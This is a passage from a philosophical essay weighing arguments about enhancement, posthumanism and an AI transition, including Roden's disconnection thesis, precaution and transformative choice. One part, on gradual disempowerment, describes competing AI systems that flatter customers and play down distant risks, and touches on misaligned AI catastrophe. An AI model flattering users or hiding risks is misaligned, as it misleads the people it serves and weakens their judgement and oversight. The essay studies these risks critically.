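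Bostrom replies that a person whose genes were chosen for her would have just as much choice as if chance had picked them, and perhaps more, since health, talent and self-control usually make more lives possible than they rule out. He adds that in the 1970s people predicted severe psychological damage to children who learned that they had been conceived through IVF, and that the prediction was entirely wrong. According to Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, Habermas grants that he has no single unanswerable argument, that nothing he says counts against adults altering their own genes, and that his case would fail if an alteration widened a child's choices. A competent designer would aim to widen them, so his case holds only against narrow designs, such as one that suits a child to a single profession.

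Metapsychology objects that the genome is not a program, because genes are one influence among many and shape a person only in combination with the rest. This weakens the case against genetic design but makes Habermas more relevant to AI, because it means that someone can help to design a person without changing her genes. A company that sets the character of an AI tutor influences millions of children it will never meet, who have no comparable influence on the company. The children can argue with the tutor, which by Habermas's contrast leaves them freer than a genetically designed child, but this does not let them argue with the people who built it.

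The philosopher Hans Jonas had made a related complaint, that whoever masters human nature first holds power over everyone born later. He called the result "the future bondage of the living to the dead". Bostrom answers that later generations will have better technology and can undo whatever they dislike. This is convincing for a gene that a future clinic could edit back, but less so for an economy or a legal system built around AI, which no individual could reverse alone.

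### Species-relative value

Agar bases his objection to radical enhancement on what he calls species relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. On this view, human beings should judge an enhancement by human standards, and a gain in raw capacity may count for little by those standards. Agar accepts that people want longer lives and stronger minds but, as Blackford reports, fears that radical enhancement would serve some human values at the expense of others.

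Life extension is one of Agar's examples. Suppose someone who can expect to live another 40 years takes up a hobby that carries a one-in-a-million chance of death each time. Each outing shortens her expected life by about 21 minutes. If a treatment stops her ageing and she can now expect another thousand years, each outing shortens it by nearly nine hours. The expected loss from driving to see a friend grows in the same way. Agar predicts that people who did not age would develop an extreme and restricting fear of death. They would live longer but lose much of the travel, sport and easy company that people also value. He also fears that they would grow detached from the people and causes they love now.

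Blackford thinks it is speculative to predict that much longer lives would make people more cautious. Aubrey de Grey, a leading advocate of life extension, makes the same prediction and admits to being afraid of driving, but Blackford suspects that this fear is peculiar to de Grey. People with longer lives ahead of them would lose more years by dying, but that doesn't settle the matter, since few people choose their hobbies by calculating how much life expectancy they might lose. Twenty-year-olds have far more years to lose than 80-year-olds, yet they are not generally more cautious.

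Blackford argues more broadly that human beings share too few values to provide the standard Agar wants. Nearly everyone cares about the security of their society, loves their kin and feels some empathy for strangers. Beyond that, values differ between cultures and individuals, and some of the conflicts look permanent. A longer list of shared values might include rich experience and the power to act on the world, both of which favour enhancement, but it need not include remaining human. Blackford suggests that Agar would do better to appeal to whatever values he and his readers happen to hold.

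This is a good reply to the theory, but it doesn't refute the example. Anyone who enjoys both long life and mountaineering faces Agar's trade-off, whatever the rest of the species thinks. The reply also makes it harder to judge an AI transition as a whole. Without a common human standard, the question of whether it would diminish human nature becomes many questions about what particular people care about, and their answers may conflict.

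Species relativism is reassuring about changes that leave human bodies alone. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but people still play chess and follow human champions because they admire what a human being can do. If many human values are like this, machines could surpass people at almost everything and leave those values intact. The danger Agar describes would arise if people altered themselves to keep up with them.

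### Limits that give life its shape

Another group of critics argues that good things in life depend on limits and would be lost without them. Death is the usual example. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal life would eventually become unbearably boring, and Samuel Scheffler holds that people should embrace being mortal. Niko Kolodny asked Scheffler why people should not "chafe at being confined to the merely human". Against Williams, Blackford cites Richard Momeyer, who points out that the world is too varied to run out of new experiences and that appetites such as hunger renew themselves. Momeyer assumes that those appetites stay strong, which is reasonable for someone who only stops ageing but less certain for someone who can edit her own desires.

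Michael Sandel's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) concerns a different limit, on choice. He argues that the drive to master human nature makes people forget that their talents are partly a gift. People who regard their success as good luck have a reason to share with the less lucky, and he fears they would feel this less if they saw their talents as achievements. Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics when it wrote *Beyond Therapy*, goes further. He asks for special respect for the gift of our own nature, and predicts that at the moment of triumph "Promethean man will become a contented cow".

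Bostrom answers Kass, much as Buchanan would, that nature's gifts include cancer and dementia, which people rightly refuse. This does not fully answer Sandel, who welcomes medicine. A better answer to Sandel is that a child with designed talents has not earned them either. She owes them to luck in her parents' choices rather than in her genes, so she has just as much reason to share with others. Sandel's argument is also hard to apply to AI. Most people would neither choose an AI transition nor be able to master it, which is close to the opposite of the human mastery he fears.

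Kass cites *Brave New World*, and Bostrom's reply only partly succeeds. Bostrom rightly notes that the rulers in Huxley's novel deliberately stunted people rather than enhancing them, so the book is not a warning against raising human abilities. But an AI transition might make people comfortable without raising their abilities, and then comparing them to cows would be fair.

Sotala's 2012 essay *Technology will destroy human nature* proposes a mechanism for the argument from limits. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to infect anything or build a protein coat. After 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because shorter strands copied faster and crowded out the rest. Sotala fears that people could lose traits in a similar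 way. They tell stories, make friends and have separate minds partly because their environment and biology force them to. Technology could remove those constraints one by one, and people who then shed the traits they no longer needed would outcompete those who kept them.

His list of threatened constraints includes the facts that minds cannot merge, people cannot rewrite their desires, and nobody can copy the best workers. In one of his most disturbing examples, taken from Bostrom, people might hand over arithmetic to outside programs, then language, then decisions about their own lives, until no conscious experience remained. People who lose some skill at tasks they now delegate to AI have taken a much smaller step, and they could still practise those tasks.

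Sotala's essay depends only on a modest view of human nature, that some widespread human traits are worth keeping. Its weak point is the comparison with Spiegelman's RNA experiment. Spiegelman kept transferring the RNA, and only copying speed mattered. Human societies reward many other things and can make rules about competition. A reader of the essay observed that human development has so far gone the opposite way, towards more complexity. Cave fish, Sotala's own example, take up to a few thousand years to lose their sight. Ordinary human reproduction is also slow, which leaves time to respond. Copied minds could multiply much faster, so the comparison fits them worryingly well. Bostrom's proposed remedy is a "singleton", a single authority able to control evolution. Sotala expects it to fail, and a world with one unchallengeable authority would raise other worries.

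### Keeping what already exists

The arguments so far all claim that life after the transition would be worse in some respect, but G. A. Cohen's argument would apply even if it were better. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, Cohen defended a bias in favour of existing valuable things. On this view, a museum has a reason not to destroy a fine painting in exchange for a slightly finer one, because valuing a painting means valuing that particular painting, not the quantity of value it contains.

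In an AI transition, this argument gives people a reason to keep crafts, languages, institutions and perhaps forms of human life that already have value, even if AI could supply better ones.

Cohen accepted that the bias has limits. A large enough gain can outweigh it. It also protects only what is valuable, so it gives nobody a reason to preserve injustice and would hardly protect dementia or dangerous work. The bias fits particular things better than kinds of thing. Individual human beings die and others replace them, and nobody thinks a birth wrongs the dead. Applying Cohen's view to human nature therefore requires treating the human way of life as a single valuable thing that persists as its members change, as a university does. This is plausible, but it is an addition to his argument.

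The argument's conclusion also depends on when people apply it. Before the transition, it favours human life as it exists now. Afterwards, it would favour the new forms of life, if they were valuable, and give people a reason not to go back. Two people who fully agreed with Cohen could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they lived at different times.

### Losing control without any change to the body

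People could also lose much of what matters about them while their bodies, brains and abilities stayed the same. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without AI systems rebelling. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depended on people. A government that relies on its citizens' work, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. As AI replaces people as workers, makers of culture and officials, such reasons weaken. Losses in one area then cause losses in the others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and culture in turn shapes the economy and politics. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent.

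The argument is similar to Sotala's. Competition has favoured cultures that kept people alive and productive, but it would stop doing so once human labour had no economic value. Culture can change much faster than bodies, so the slowness of human reproduction offers no protection here.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that everyone would lose power. People would stop earning wages, but those who owned capital would still receive income from it, and governments could tax any money that AI systems earned. If AI reliably did what its users wanted, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control. On that assumption, the reply estimates that the disempowerment of all humans is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe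 from misaligned AI. This is a strong objection to the word "humanity" in the original paper's title, but it doesn't show that the billions of people who own almost no capital would keep their power.

The same reply also describes a more worrying version. Suppose about 20 AI companies compete for customers who prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who hand over more to AI get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, for example that the world 20 years from now is not their concern. Those who want the truth can still buy it, but their share of the world's resources shrinks. People's judgement would deteriorate along with their power, so fewer of them would notice the loss.

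Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. In them, feedback only makes things worse, and societies never examine their own condition and fight about it. People also act on what they expect. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, the expectation of powerful AI could set off conflicts before the AI arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". He is right that a decline without opposition would be historically odd. But much successful resistance has relied on leverage. Strikes work because employers need workers, and an AI transition would remove that need. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, while people are still necessary.

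The disagreement is about value as well as likelihood. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, because human beings are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. It compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. On this view, what matters is whether the decisions are good for people. But parents usually want their children to grow up, however well they are looked after. Similarly, anyone who thinks that governing themselves is part of a good human life would see people as diminished by a society that made all their decisions for them, even if the decisions were excellent.

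The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with the condition of workers in industrial society. The shared date links AI to an earlier economic change that transformed people's lives without changing their biology. Catholic teaching holds that people have dignity because God made them in his image. A more intelligent machine could not take that dignity away, but people could still end up living in ways unworthy of it.

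In October 2026 Leo told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that legal personhood for AI systems risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. The point about responsibility doesn't depend on his theology, which many people will reject. Fukuyama leaves God out of his account of rights because, as Locke saw, political agreement on religion is hard to reach. If an AI system wrongly sends someone to prison, that person can reasonably demand an explanation from a human who had the power to decide otherwise, even if the system makes fewer mistakes than a judge.

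## The argument that only a later judgement is possible

Bostrom, Fukuyama and Agar disagree about what a posthuman future would be worth, but they all assume that people can say something useful about it now. The philosopher David Roden doubts this. He argues in *Posthuman Life* that the debate over enhancement "projects a human face onto an empty screen". He sets out his full reasoning in *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013), where he concludes that people can evaluate posthumans only once some exist, and that they therefore have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves.

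### The posthuman impasse

Vinge described one route to the posthuman, in which minds design better minds. Roden makes the weaker assumption that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration of any kind. He calls this view speculative posthumanism, and it could be true even if runaway self-improvement is impossible. Evolution has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and Roden sees nothing special about the present that would prevent more.

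He writes "alteration" because "enhancement" suggests a common scale on which posthumans would score higher. Suppose technology let people share a rich, wordless way of thinking, and language declined as a result. They might lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express, such as the belief that snow is white, and gain an ability that no present human has a concept of. Bostrom's definition fits such beings badly because it requires a familiar capacity raised far above the human maximum.

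If today's engineers might be helping to create such beings, they can either account for posthumans, by weighing the ethics of contributing to their creation, or discount them, by considering only what technology will do to humans and their modestly enhanced successors. Discounting posthumans looks irresponsible, because human technology would have produced them and the stakes for humans would be very high. But accounting for them may be impossible, because they might differ from us so much that we could not tell whether their lives were worth living. Roden calls this double bind the posthuman impasse.

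Roden illustrates this with *Accelerando*, a novel by Charles Stross. In its "Economics 2.0", software agents trade too fast for anyone with a continuous personal consciousness to keep up, and they pulverise inhabited planets to put the matter to more "productive" use. Readers know that this is dreadful because Stross, as the author, decides that it is. People who met real posthumans would have no author to decide this for them. Roden even warns against assuming that a world with posthumans but no humans would be worse than one with humans but no posthumans.

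### The Wide Human and the rejected essence

To find a way out, Roden asks what it would mean to cease to be human. A traditional answer is that it means losing an essential property, one that every human must have. If humans had such properties, people could judge posthumans in advance by working out which of them each route to the posthuman would remove and how bad that loss would be. For example, if humans are necessarily moral persons, a route that destroyed the capacity for moral choice would lead to beings that were not persons, and people could count this as a loss without ever meeting one.

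Roden thinks we can do without the idea of a human essence, and probably should. His reasons resemble Mayr's objection to fixed species. He argues that the best scientific explanations of how bodies, tools and societies came about appeal to particular things acting on one another, not to essences. On this view, a species is itself a large, scattered individual with a history. Agar similarly proposes that posthumans would be a population that no longer interbred with mainstream humans. Roden objects that this test suits the evolutionary past better than the future, because genetic engineers can move genes between species and artificial minds would not breed at all.

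Roden replaces the idea of a human essence with a network, the "Wide Human", which consists of biological humans together with the languages, laws, cities, domestic animals and machines they live with. The parts depend on each other. A financial market would stop without people, and people could not do long division without number systems and routines they learn from others. Some of these tools have also changed human bodies. Dairy farming, which he dates to around 10,000 BC, favoured genes that let adults digest milk.

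In Roden's sense, something becomes posthuman when technical change enables it to function and reproduce outside this network, or when it descends from something that did so. The split could be slow or partial. However clever they are, AI systems have not disconnected from the network if people build, repair and power their hardware.

Advance judgement depends less on the idea of a human essence than it might seem to. People can value sympathy, and ask whether a proposed change would leave it intact, without believing that it is a necessary condition of being human. The evaluative sense of human nature requires only a list of features people value. Roden gives good reasons to doubt that nature supplies a complete and permanent list, but people can still use an incomplete one to judge changes in advance.

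*The King of Weird Futures*, a review of Roden's book in Utopia or Dystopia, suggests that people could adopt one rule beforehand, that any posthumans should suffer less than we do. The reviewer argues that people have learned some moral lessons from their history, as a parent may learn from a difficult youth, and that it would be odd to ignore those lessons when deciding what to create.

The same reviewer doubts that the greatest upheavals would come from anything that splits off from the Wide Human. Animals isolated on an island diverge quickly from their relatives, but technology now develops across a connected world, and the Wide Human has far more power than any separate enclave would to turn a novelty into a transformation. This objection matters a great deal for an AI transition, which could go very well or very badly for people without any disconnection. The translator whom nobody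 needs and the citizens whose government no longer depends on their work would both still be inside the Wide Human, so Roden's argument does not cover them even if he is right about disconnection.

### Diachronic emergence

Roden bases his argument for waiting on diachronic emergence, an idea he takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A property is diachronically emergent if it results from a process over time and nobody can infer it from the process's initial state. The only way to discover such a property is to let the process run.

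The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a standard example of a process like this. Each square on a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its present state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The rules are simple, but there is no general method for determining, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out, so often one has to run it and see.

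From here the argument goes as follows:

1. A disconnection would have no precedent, and technologies with little in common might cause one.
2. The only sure way to show that an imagined technology is feasible is to build a working model of it. Roden's example is controlled nuclear fusion.
3. Until a feasible precursor exists, then, nobody can reliably say which technology would lead to a disconnection, let alone what the resulting beings would be like.
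4. Disconnections are therefore probably diachronically emergent, and nobody can predict their morally important features before they happen.
5. People have an interest in evaluating the posthumans they might create.
6. So they have an interest in bringing about the conditions in which they could do so, by making posthumans or becoming posthuman.

In an earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden allowed that a simulation might forecast a disconnection. But he thought that any simulation powerful enough to do so might also be powerful enough to set off a singularity.

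The argument holds that what people cannot predict beforehand they can understand afterwards. Humphreys notes that each type of event can surprise people in this way only once, because after observing one they can predict others of the same type from the same causes. Roden also denies that posthumans would be impossible to understand in principle. In 2010, his *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* had described speculative posthumanism as the view that they might be "unintelligible in human terms". By 2013 he held that permanent unintelligibility would require a fixed limit on human thought, which is the sort of essence he had given up. Posthumans might still baffle people in practice, but the technology that produced them might also produce interpreters, such as people who could think both in sentences and in the new wordless way.

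The fourth step is too strong. In the Game of Life, the rules guarantee that a change spreads by at most one square per turn, even though nobody can foresee the fate of every pattern. Similarly, some facts about posthumans follow from Roden's definition. Beings that can function and reproduce outside human society do not need human beings. They would presumably need energy and materials, as anything that maintains and copies itself does, and they might want some that people are using.

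This independence matters morally. Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that no longer need people, and the same worry applies to disconnected beings. Roden intends his definition to leave the nature of posthumans open, and it does leave open what their minds would be like. But because it defines posthumans by their independence, it gives people a reason to worry before any exist.

The first step is also in tension with the promise that the obscurity will lift. If very different technologies could cause disconnections, watching one of them would teach people mainly about that one. A society that had produced uploaded minds would know something about them but very little about synthetic organisms. Its later judgement would apply to one kind of posthuman, and the next kind might be just as hard to judge in advance as the first.

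The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani rejects the idea of an unknowable successor for a different reason. Le (2019) reports in *Spirit in the Crypt* that Negarestani criticises Roden's thesis, among others, and compares such views to an "apophatic theology", which describes God only by what he is not. Roden had used the same comparison against believers in a human essence. Negarestani argues in *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI* that any agent that revises itself, appraises values and acts purposefully on what it knows must share certain abilities with human beings, whatever it is made of. According to Le, he traces these abilities to social life and a public language.

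If that is right, people already know that some posthumans could give and ask for reasons. But they would know little about how those posthumans would behave, since Negarestani's examples of deliberate interaction include "threat and plotting" as well as negotiation. Le thinks that Negarestani's objections fail against their main target, the antihumanist philosopher Nick Land.

### From wanting to know to wanting to make

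Even if people could learn the value of posthuman life only by creating it, they might have stronger reasons not to create it. Doctors have a real interest in knowing exactly how much radiation kills half the people exposed to it, but that interest doesn't come close to justifying irradiating people to find out.

The duty to account for posthumans is also conditional. A company that sells a drug ought to find out what the drug does, but it can meet that obligation by not selling it. Likewise, people who never make posthumans have none to account for. Roden could fairly reply that posthumans might arrive anyway, as an unplanned result of ordinary research, so abstaining is not really an option. But that is a reason to watch research closely and prepare to understand whatever appears, not to make posthumans arrive sooner or to make more kinds of them.

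Roden's conclusion became more cautious over time. He ends the early abstract with "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration" and says that becoming posthuman is better than standing by as a witness, because those who change may be able to shape posthuman life. In the 2013 essay, he recommends becoming posthuman only where this is likely to make posthumans easier to understand. Anyone who followed this advice would judge the result with an altered mind, which raises doubts about their verdict. The verdict might also come too late to act on, because beings that live outside human society might be very hard to call back.

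### The precautionary principle

Roden anticipates the objection that making posthumans is too dangerous, and considers it in the form of the precautionary principle. Its wording varies, but every version places a heavier burden of proof on those who argue for an activity that might cause widespread harm than on those who argue against it. Advocates of a disconnection would therefore have to show that it will not go very wrong. If disconnections are diachronically emergent, nobody can show this beforehand, so the principle seems to forbid causing one, which is the only way to evaluate it.

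Roden replies by distinguishing strict precaution from reasonable precaution. Strict precaution forbids any technical choice whose long-range effects are uncertain. But giving up a technology also has uncertain long-range effects, which could be disastrous for societies as dependent on technology as ours. Strict precaution therefore forbids almost every technological decision, including the cautious ones. Reasonable precaution would require some evidence of possible harm before any restriction, and Roden argues that nobody will have that evidence until society is on the verge of a disconnection.

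Roden compares this to the history of computing. Modern programming languages draw on formal languages that George Boole, Gottlob Frege and others developed in the nineteenth century. Nobody at the time could have predicted how their work would affect the world, because it looked like a purely abstract exercise and there was no computing industry to compare it with. Roden sees no reason to think that people today can better predict the distant effects of current research. He argues that those who want to be selectively cautious must therefore get into a position to recognise the danger. He concludes that trying to make or become posthumans is compatible with a reasonable precautionary principle.

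That conclusion goes further than the argument does. On Roden's account, the evidence appears when society is poised for a disconnection, before it happens. Cautious people would need to come close to a disconnection to see the evidence, but they would not need to go through with it. A government could accept everything Roden says about Frege and Boole, allow research as far as a working precursor, and prohibit the last step.

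Roden's book suggests the reply that no government has that much control. It describes technology as driving its own growth, because a technique developed in one field leads to new techniques in others, often in ways nobody foresaw. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this limits precaution, because regulators will probably flag a dangerous technology too late, and people may not notice that they are going through a transition until it is over.

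This problem is serious for anyone who hopes to stop at the threshold, and equally serious for Roden. If nobody can steer the process well enough to prevent a bad disconnection, it is hard to see how anybody could steer it towards a good one. People with an interest in making posthumans would then be unable to act on it deliberately.

The history of logic also supports a narrower conclusion than Roden draws from it. Boole's contemporaries failed to foresee what would happen a century later, but this does not show that engineers with a prototype would be equally unable to predict the next few years. Roden himself expects those engineers to know much more than anyone did before the prototype existed.

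The early abstract argued more boldly that precaution makes sense only when people know the worst case, and that they cannot know it with posthumans. But the 2013 essay names a very bad case, the rapid extinction of all humans, and adds that there might be something even worse. People can know that extinction would be bad for human beings without understanding a posthuman mind, and it is bad enough to justify caution whether or not a worse outcome exists.

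The transhumanist Max More makes a more practical complaint, that precautionary regulation reduces learning by forbidding trial and error. The blog dw2, which quotes him, responds that many people who fear an AI catastrophe want to steer development rather than stop it. More's point is strong where people can survive their errors and correct them, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from the error.

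### A disconnection that nobody could recognise

Roden later extended his argument in a way that creates a problem for his own solution. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) begins with a gap in the definition. A discarded phone no longer serves any human purpose, but it would be silly to call it posthuman. Roden therefore says that only agents can disconnect, so he has to explain what an agent is.

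On a demanding account of agency, agents are persons, who can reflect on themselves and answer to reasons within a moral community. Roden rejects this account, partly because it would guarantee that posthumans resembled us in important ways. In his book he preferred a less demanding one, on which an agent is a system that maintains itself. Its "functional autonomy" is its ability to use the world to survive while becoming useful to other things. Roden's example of losing this autonomy is arthritis, which people experience as a harm because it reduces what they can do.

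In *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞*, Naomi Nemura (根村, 2023) examines the ethics that Roden builds on this idea. On Nemura's reading of Roden, the power to break off old relationships and form new ones sustains a self when technology keeps changing its surroundings. Nemura stresses that this describes how such selves survive, and that people still have to decide whether to adopt it as an ethic.

Those who do adopt it gain a standard they can apply in advance, which Roden's argument was supposed to rule out. If losing functional autonomy is a harm, then a transition that left people unable to feed or govern themselves without AI would harm them in that respect, and they could know this before it began.

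Roden's 2018 paper then weakens the standard by describing a "hyperplastic" being, which can change its own structure as finely as it likes. Roden assumes that thoughts depend on physical states but that nobody can infer one from the other. A hyperplastic being would then never know whether its next change would delete a belief or a desire, so concepts like "belief" and "desire" would be useless to it. It would also have no fixed structure to maintain, so it would not meet even the thin definition of an agent.

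Roden concludes that there is no principled way to tell when a disconnection has occurred. He adds that people "cannot deliberate on becoming posthuman without pre-empting" their own deliberation, because the change would alter who counts as a participant in the decision. He still holds that people can identify or evaluate posthuman prospects only by bringing them about. The earlier essay's solution to the impasse was a later judgement, but people cannot know when to make it if they cannot recognise a disconnection.

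The hyperplastic being is too extreme a case to support all this. Roden admits that nothing like it may be possible in our world, and he offers it as a warning against parochial ideas of agency, not as a proof. It also does not follow that a being cannot learn what it cannot deduce. A psychiatrist cannot deduce a patient's mood from the chemistry of a drug, but she can adjust the dose, ask the patient how he feels and keep a record. A hyperplastic being could similarly experiment on itself, at least with small changes. Even if people could not recognise it as an agent, they would still notice if they lost their crops or power stations.

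### Comparing lives and adding them up

Holm thinks fundamental philosophical problems make it close to impossible to judge whether a posthuman future would be desirable. Two of these problems do not depend on Roden's theory of disconnection.

One difficulty is comparing lives of different kinds. An owl and a mouse can each live well as the animal it is, but it is much harder to say which life is better, because what counts as living well depends on the kind of animal. If posthumans differed from humans as much as owls differ from mice, there might be no common measure by which to judge their lives an improvement. Agar's species relativism leads to the same difficulty.

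People can sometimes compare how well different kinds of creature are doing. A healthy owl is plainly better off than a mouse dying slowly of thirst, and people make comparisons like this whenever they decide which animals most need help. But they cannot tell which of two creatures is better off when both are flourishing.

The arrival of owls can be bad for the mouse even if the mouse does not know what an owl's life is worth. Similarly, people can ask in advance what an AI transition would do to human beings, including whether posthumans might crowd them out, without first deciding whether posthuman lives are better than human ones. They do need to make that comparison to assess Bostrom's hope that people might become posthuman themselves.

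The other difficulty is how to add up welfare. Suppose a future population were a hundred times as large as today's, and everyone in it had today's average level of welfare. Total welfare would be a hundred times as large, so someone who judges by the total has to call this an enormous improvement, while someone who judges by the average has to say it makes no difference.

Whether to judge a future by total or average happiness becomes a practical question if uploading works, since minds that are computer files would be easy to copy. A future with trillions of mildly contented digital minds might then have more total happiness than any future for the present population, but a lower average than many of them. Forecasters could perfectly predict the number of minds and the happiness of each one and still disagree about which future was better.

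For the same reason, waiting would not help. People who lived in the larger population would know all the facts and would still have to choose between the total and the average. So posthuman futures are hard to evaluate partly because of an ethical problem that is just as hard at any date, and Roden's remedy does not help solve it. This problem concerns the value of the future as a whole more than it concerns human nature, because adding people does not make any one person's life richer or poorer.

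### Whether anyone can recommend a singularity

As Vaccari puts it in his criticism of Bostrom, unknowns cannot be reasons. This creates a dilemma for people who look forward to a singularity. If nobody can see what lies beyond it, nobody has grounds for recommending it. But if people's models still work beyond it, it is not a singularity in Vinge's sense.

Someone can have reasons to choose an experience without fully knowing what it will be like. Vaccari gives the example of someone who has never tried kite-surfing but agrees to it because she likes flying, enjoys risks and has heard that it is safe. She does not know what it will feel like, but she can give reasons that connect it to what she already values, which no one can do for a wholly unknown future.

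The dilemma applies equally to opponents of the transition. If they cannot predict what life would be like after the singularity, they have no grounds for saying it would be wretched, and can object only to the risk of going ahead.

But opacity comes in degrees, and the dilemma considers only the extremes. Vinge himself made forecasts about the far side of the singularity, and Bostrom claims to see only "the outlines of some of the nearer shores of posthumanity". A person could reasonably expect an AI transition to eliminate most diseases but have no idea what people would do with the extra years. This middle position logically escapes the dilemma, because the visible part of the future can supply reasons, while enough stays hidden for the word "singularity" to keep most of its meaning.

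Whether it escapes in practice depends on how the visible part of the transition compares with the hidden part. A partly hidden transition is easier to condemn than to recommend, because only bad news can be decisive. If people could see that nobody would survive, no hidden feature could make the transition good for human beings, since none would be there to benefit. But if they could see that disease would end, they would still have to wonder whether something hidden, such as a permanent tyranny, would spoil their healthy lives.

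People normally make choices without knowing all the consequences. Someone can decide to take a job abroad without foreseeing most of what will follow, because many people have moved abroad and she knows roughly how well or badly it tends to turn out. Nobody has that kind of experience with an AI transition. Ending most disease would count strongly in its favour, but people who could foresee only that would not yet know enough to recommend the transition.

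## Choosing a change that will alter the values used to judge it

Even someone who could foresee everything an AI transition would do to the world might not know whether to welcome it, because it would also change what she cared about. The philosopher L. A. Paul, who has studied this problem in ordinary lives, calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and also changes her values.

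### New knowledge and new values

*Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019) begins with Dracula offering you a single chance, tonight, to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted are delighted and say that only a vampire can understand the appeal. Their delight is hard to interpret because the bite may have changed what they want. Paul thinks some real decisions are like this, especially the decision to have a first child. Nobody can tell a childless person what it will be like for her to love her child, and loving the child will change her priorities.

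The textbook method for making a hard decision is to calculate expected value. For each option, one multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EV(option) = Σ probability(outcome) × value(outcome)

A bet with equal chances of winning $105 and losing $100, for example, has an expected value of $2.50.

This calculation cannot be done when a choice brings new knowledge, because one of the values is unknown beforehand. People who have never tasted durian fruit may hear that it smells like dead rats, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such reports do not tell them how much they will value the taste. Better probability estimates do not supply that value.

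A choice that would change a person's values blocks the calculation because the same outcome has one value before the change and another after it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, describes someone who prefers time with friends to time with family and knows that adopting a child would reverse the preference. He should not adopt according to his present values, but he should according to the values he would have as a parent. More evidence might help someone who doesn't know how much they would value an outcome, but he could know both sets of values exactly and still not know which to use.

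Some changes are so deep that people would not regard the person who results as themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He fears that wealth will end his ideals, and he asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if it does. Telling him that the rich man will be happy gives him no reason to look forward to the inheritance. Someone who expected uploading or a radical enhancement to replace her deepest commitments could view the resulting being the same way.

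### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul suggests that people can still make such choices by asking a different question, which is whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become by living it. They can answer that with their current values, because the wish to find out is already theirs. They don't have to guess whether they will enjoy the result.

The proposal suits someone whose choice affects nobody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a couple who had a baby purely to learn what parenthood was like would be leaving out the baby's interests. Roden's conclusion that people can evaluate posthumans only by making or becoming them has the same problem, at least for the posthumans that people would make.

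Agnes Callard, a philosopher who has written about how people acquire new values, objects that a wish for discovery gives people no reason to prefer one discovery to another. A sighted person would learn a great deal from going blind, as they would from becoming a parent, so they need a reason besides curiosity to prefer parenthood. Her objection is especially damaging in an AI transition, because someone who refused a brain implant in a society reorganised by AI would also be living in a way that nobody had lived before. Curiosity would therefore give her no reason to prefer either course.

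### Whether anyone can rationally choose a radical enhancement

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non‑)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, turn Paul's problem into an argument against some enhancements:

1. A choice is rational only if the person making it considers enough relevant information.
2. By definition, nobody can get enough of that information about a transformative experience before having it.
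3. Some enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them.
4. So it can be impossible, even in principle, to choose some enhancements rationally.

Lyreskog and McKeown have in mind dramatic changes, such as merging with other minds or feeling for all humanity the empathy that people now feel for those close to them. Losing a limb may be transformative too, but many people have lost limbs and described it, whereas no one has ever had an IQ of 500. They use "rational" in a narrow sense, to mean choosing what a person can expect to serve her own values best. They recommend that other people help with the decision, but they do not want a ban, since people are free to make other transformative choices, such as becoming parents or astronauts.

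To support the first premise, they imagine a game show. A contestant who wants as much money as possible must choose between two closed boxes. She knows that both contain money and that one contains far more. One box is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise. The other is purple and shiny and makes a loud noise. These details don't help her work out which box holds more, so it can't be true that she should take one over the other. If the host adds that purple boxes on the show always hold the bigger prize, she should take the purple one.

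The example supports a weaker premise than the one Lyreskog and McKeown need. A contestant who knows nothing useful has no reason to prefer either box, but taking one isn't irrational, and walking away from both would be silly. When someone has too little information, rationality doesn't require a particular choice, but it doesn't follow that every available choice is irrational. On this reading, the argument shows that nobody is rationally required to become radically enhanced, which is much weaker than their conclusion.

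They could reply that a person considering enhancement, unlike the contestant, also has her present life to lose. That is a better argument, but it still assumes that she must know what an experience is like before she can know its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample from three other philosophers, a mystery box that gives everyone who looks into it a good experience they cannot describe. Looking is perfectly sensible, even for someone who doesn't know what the experience will be like.

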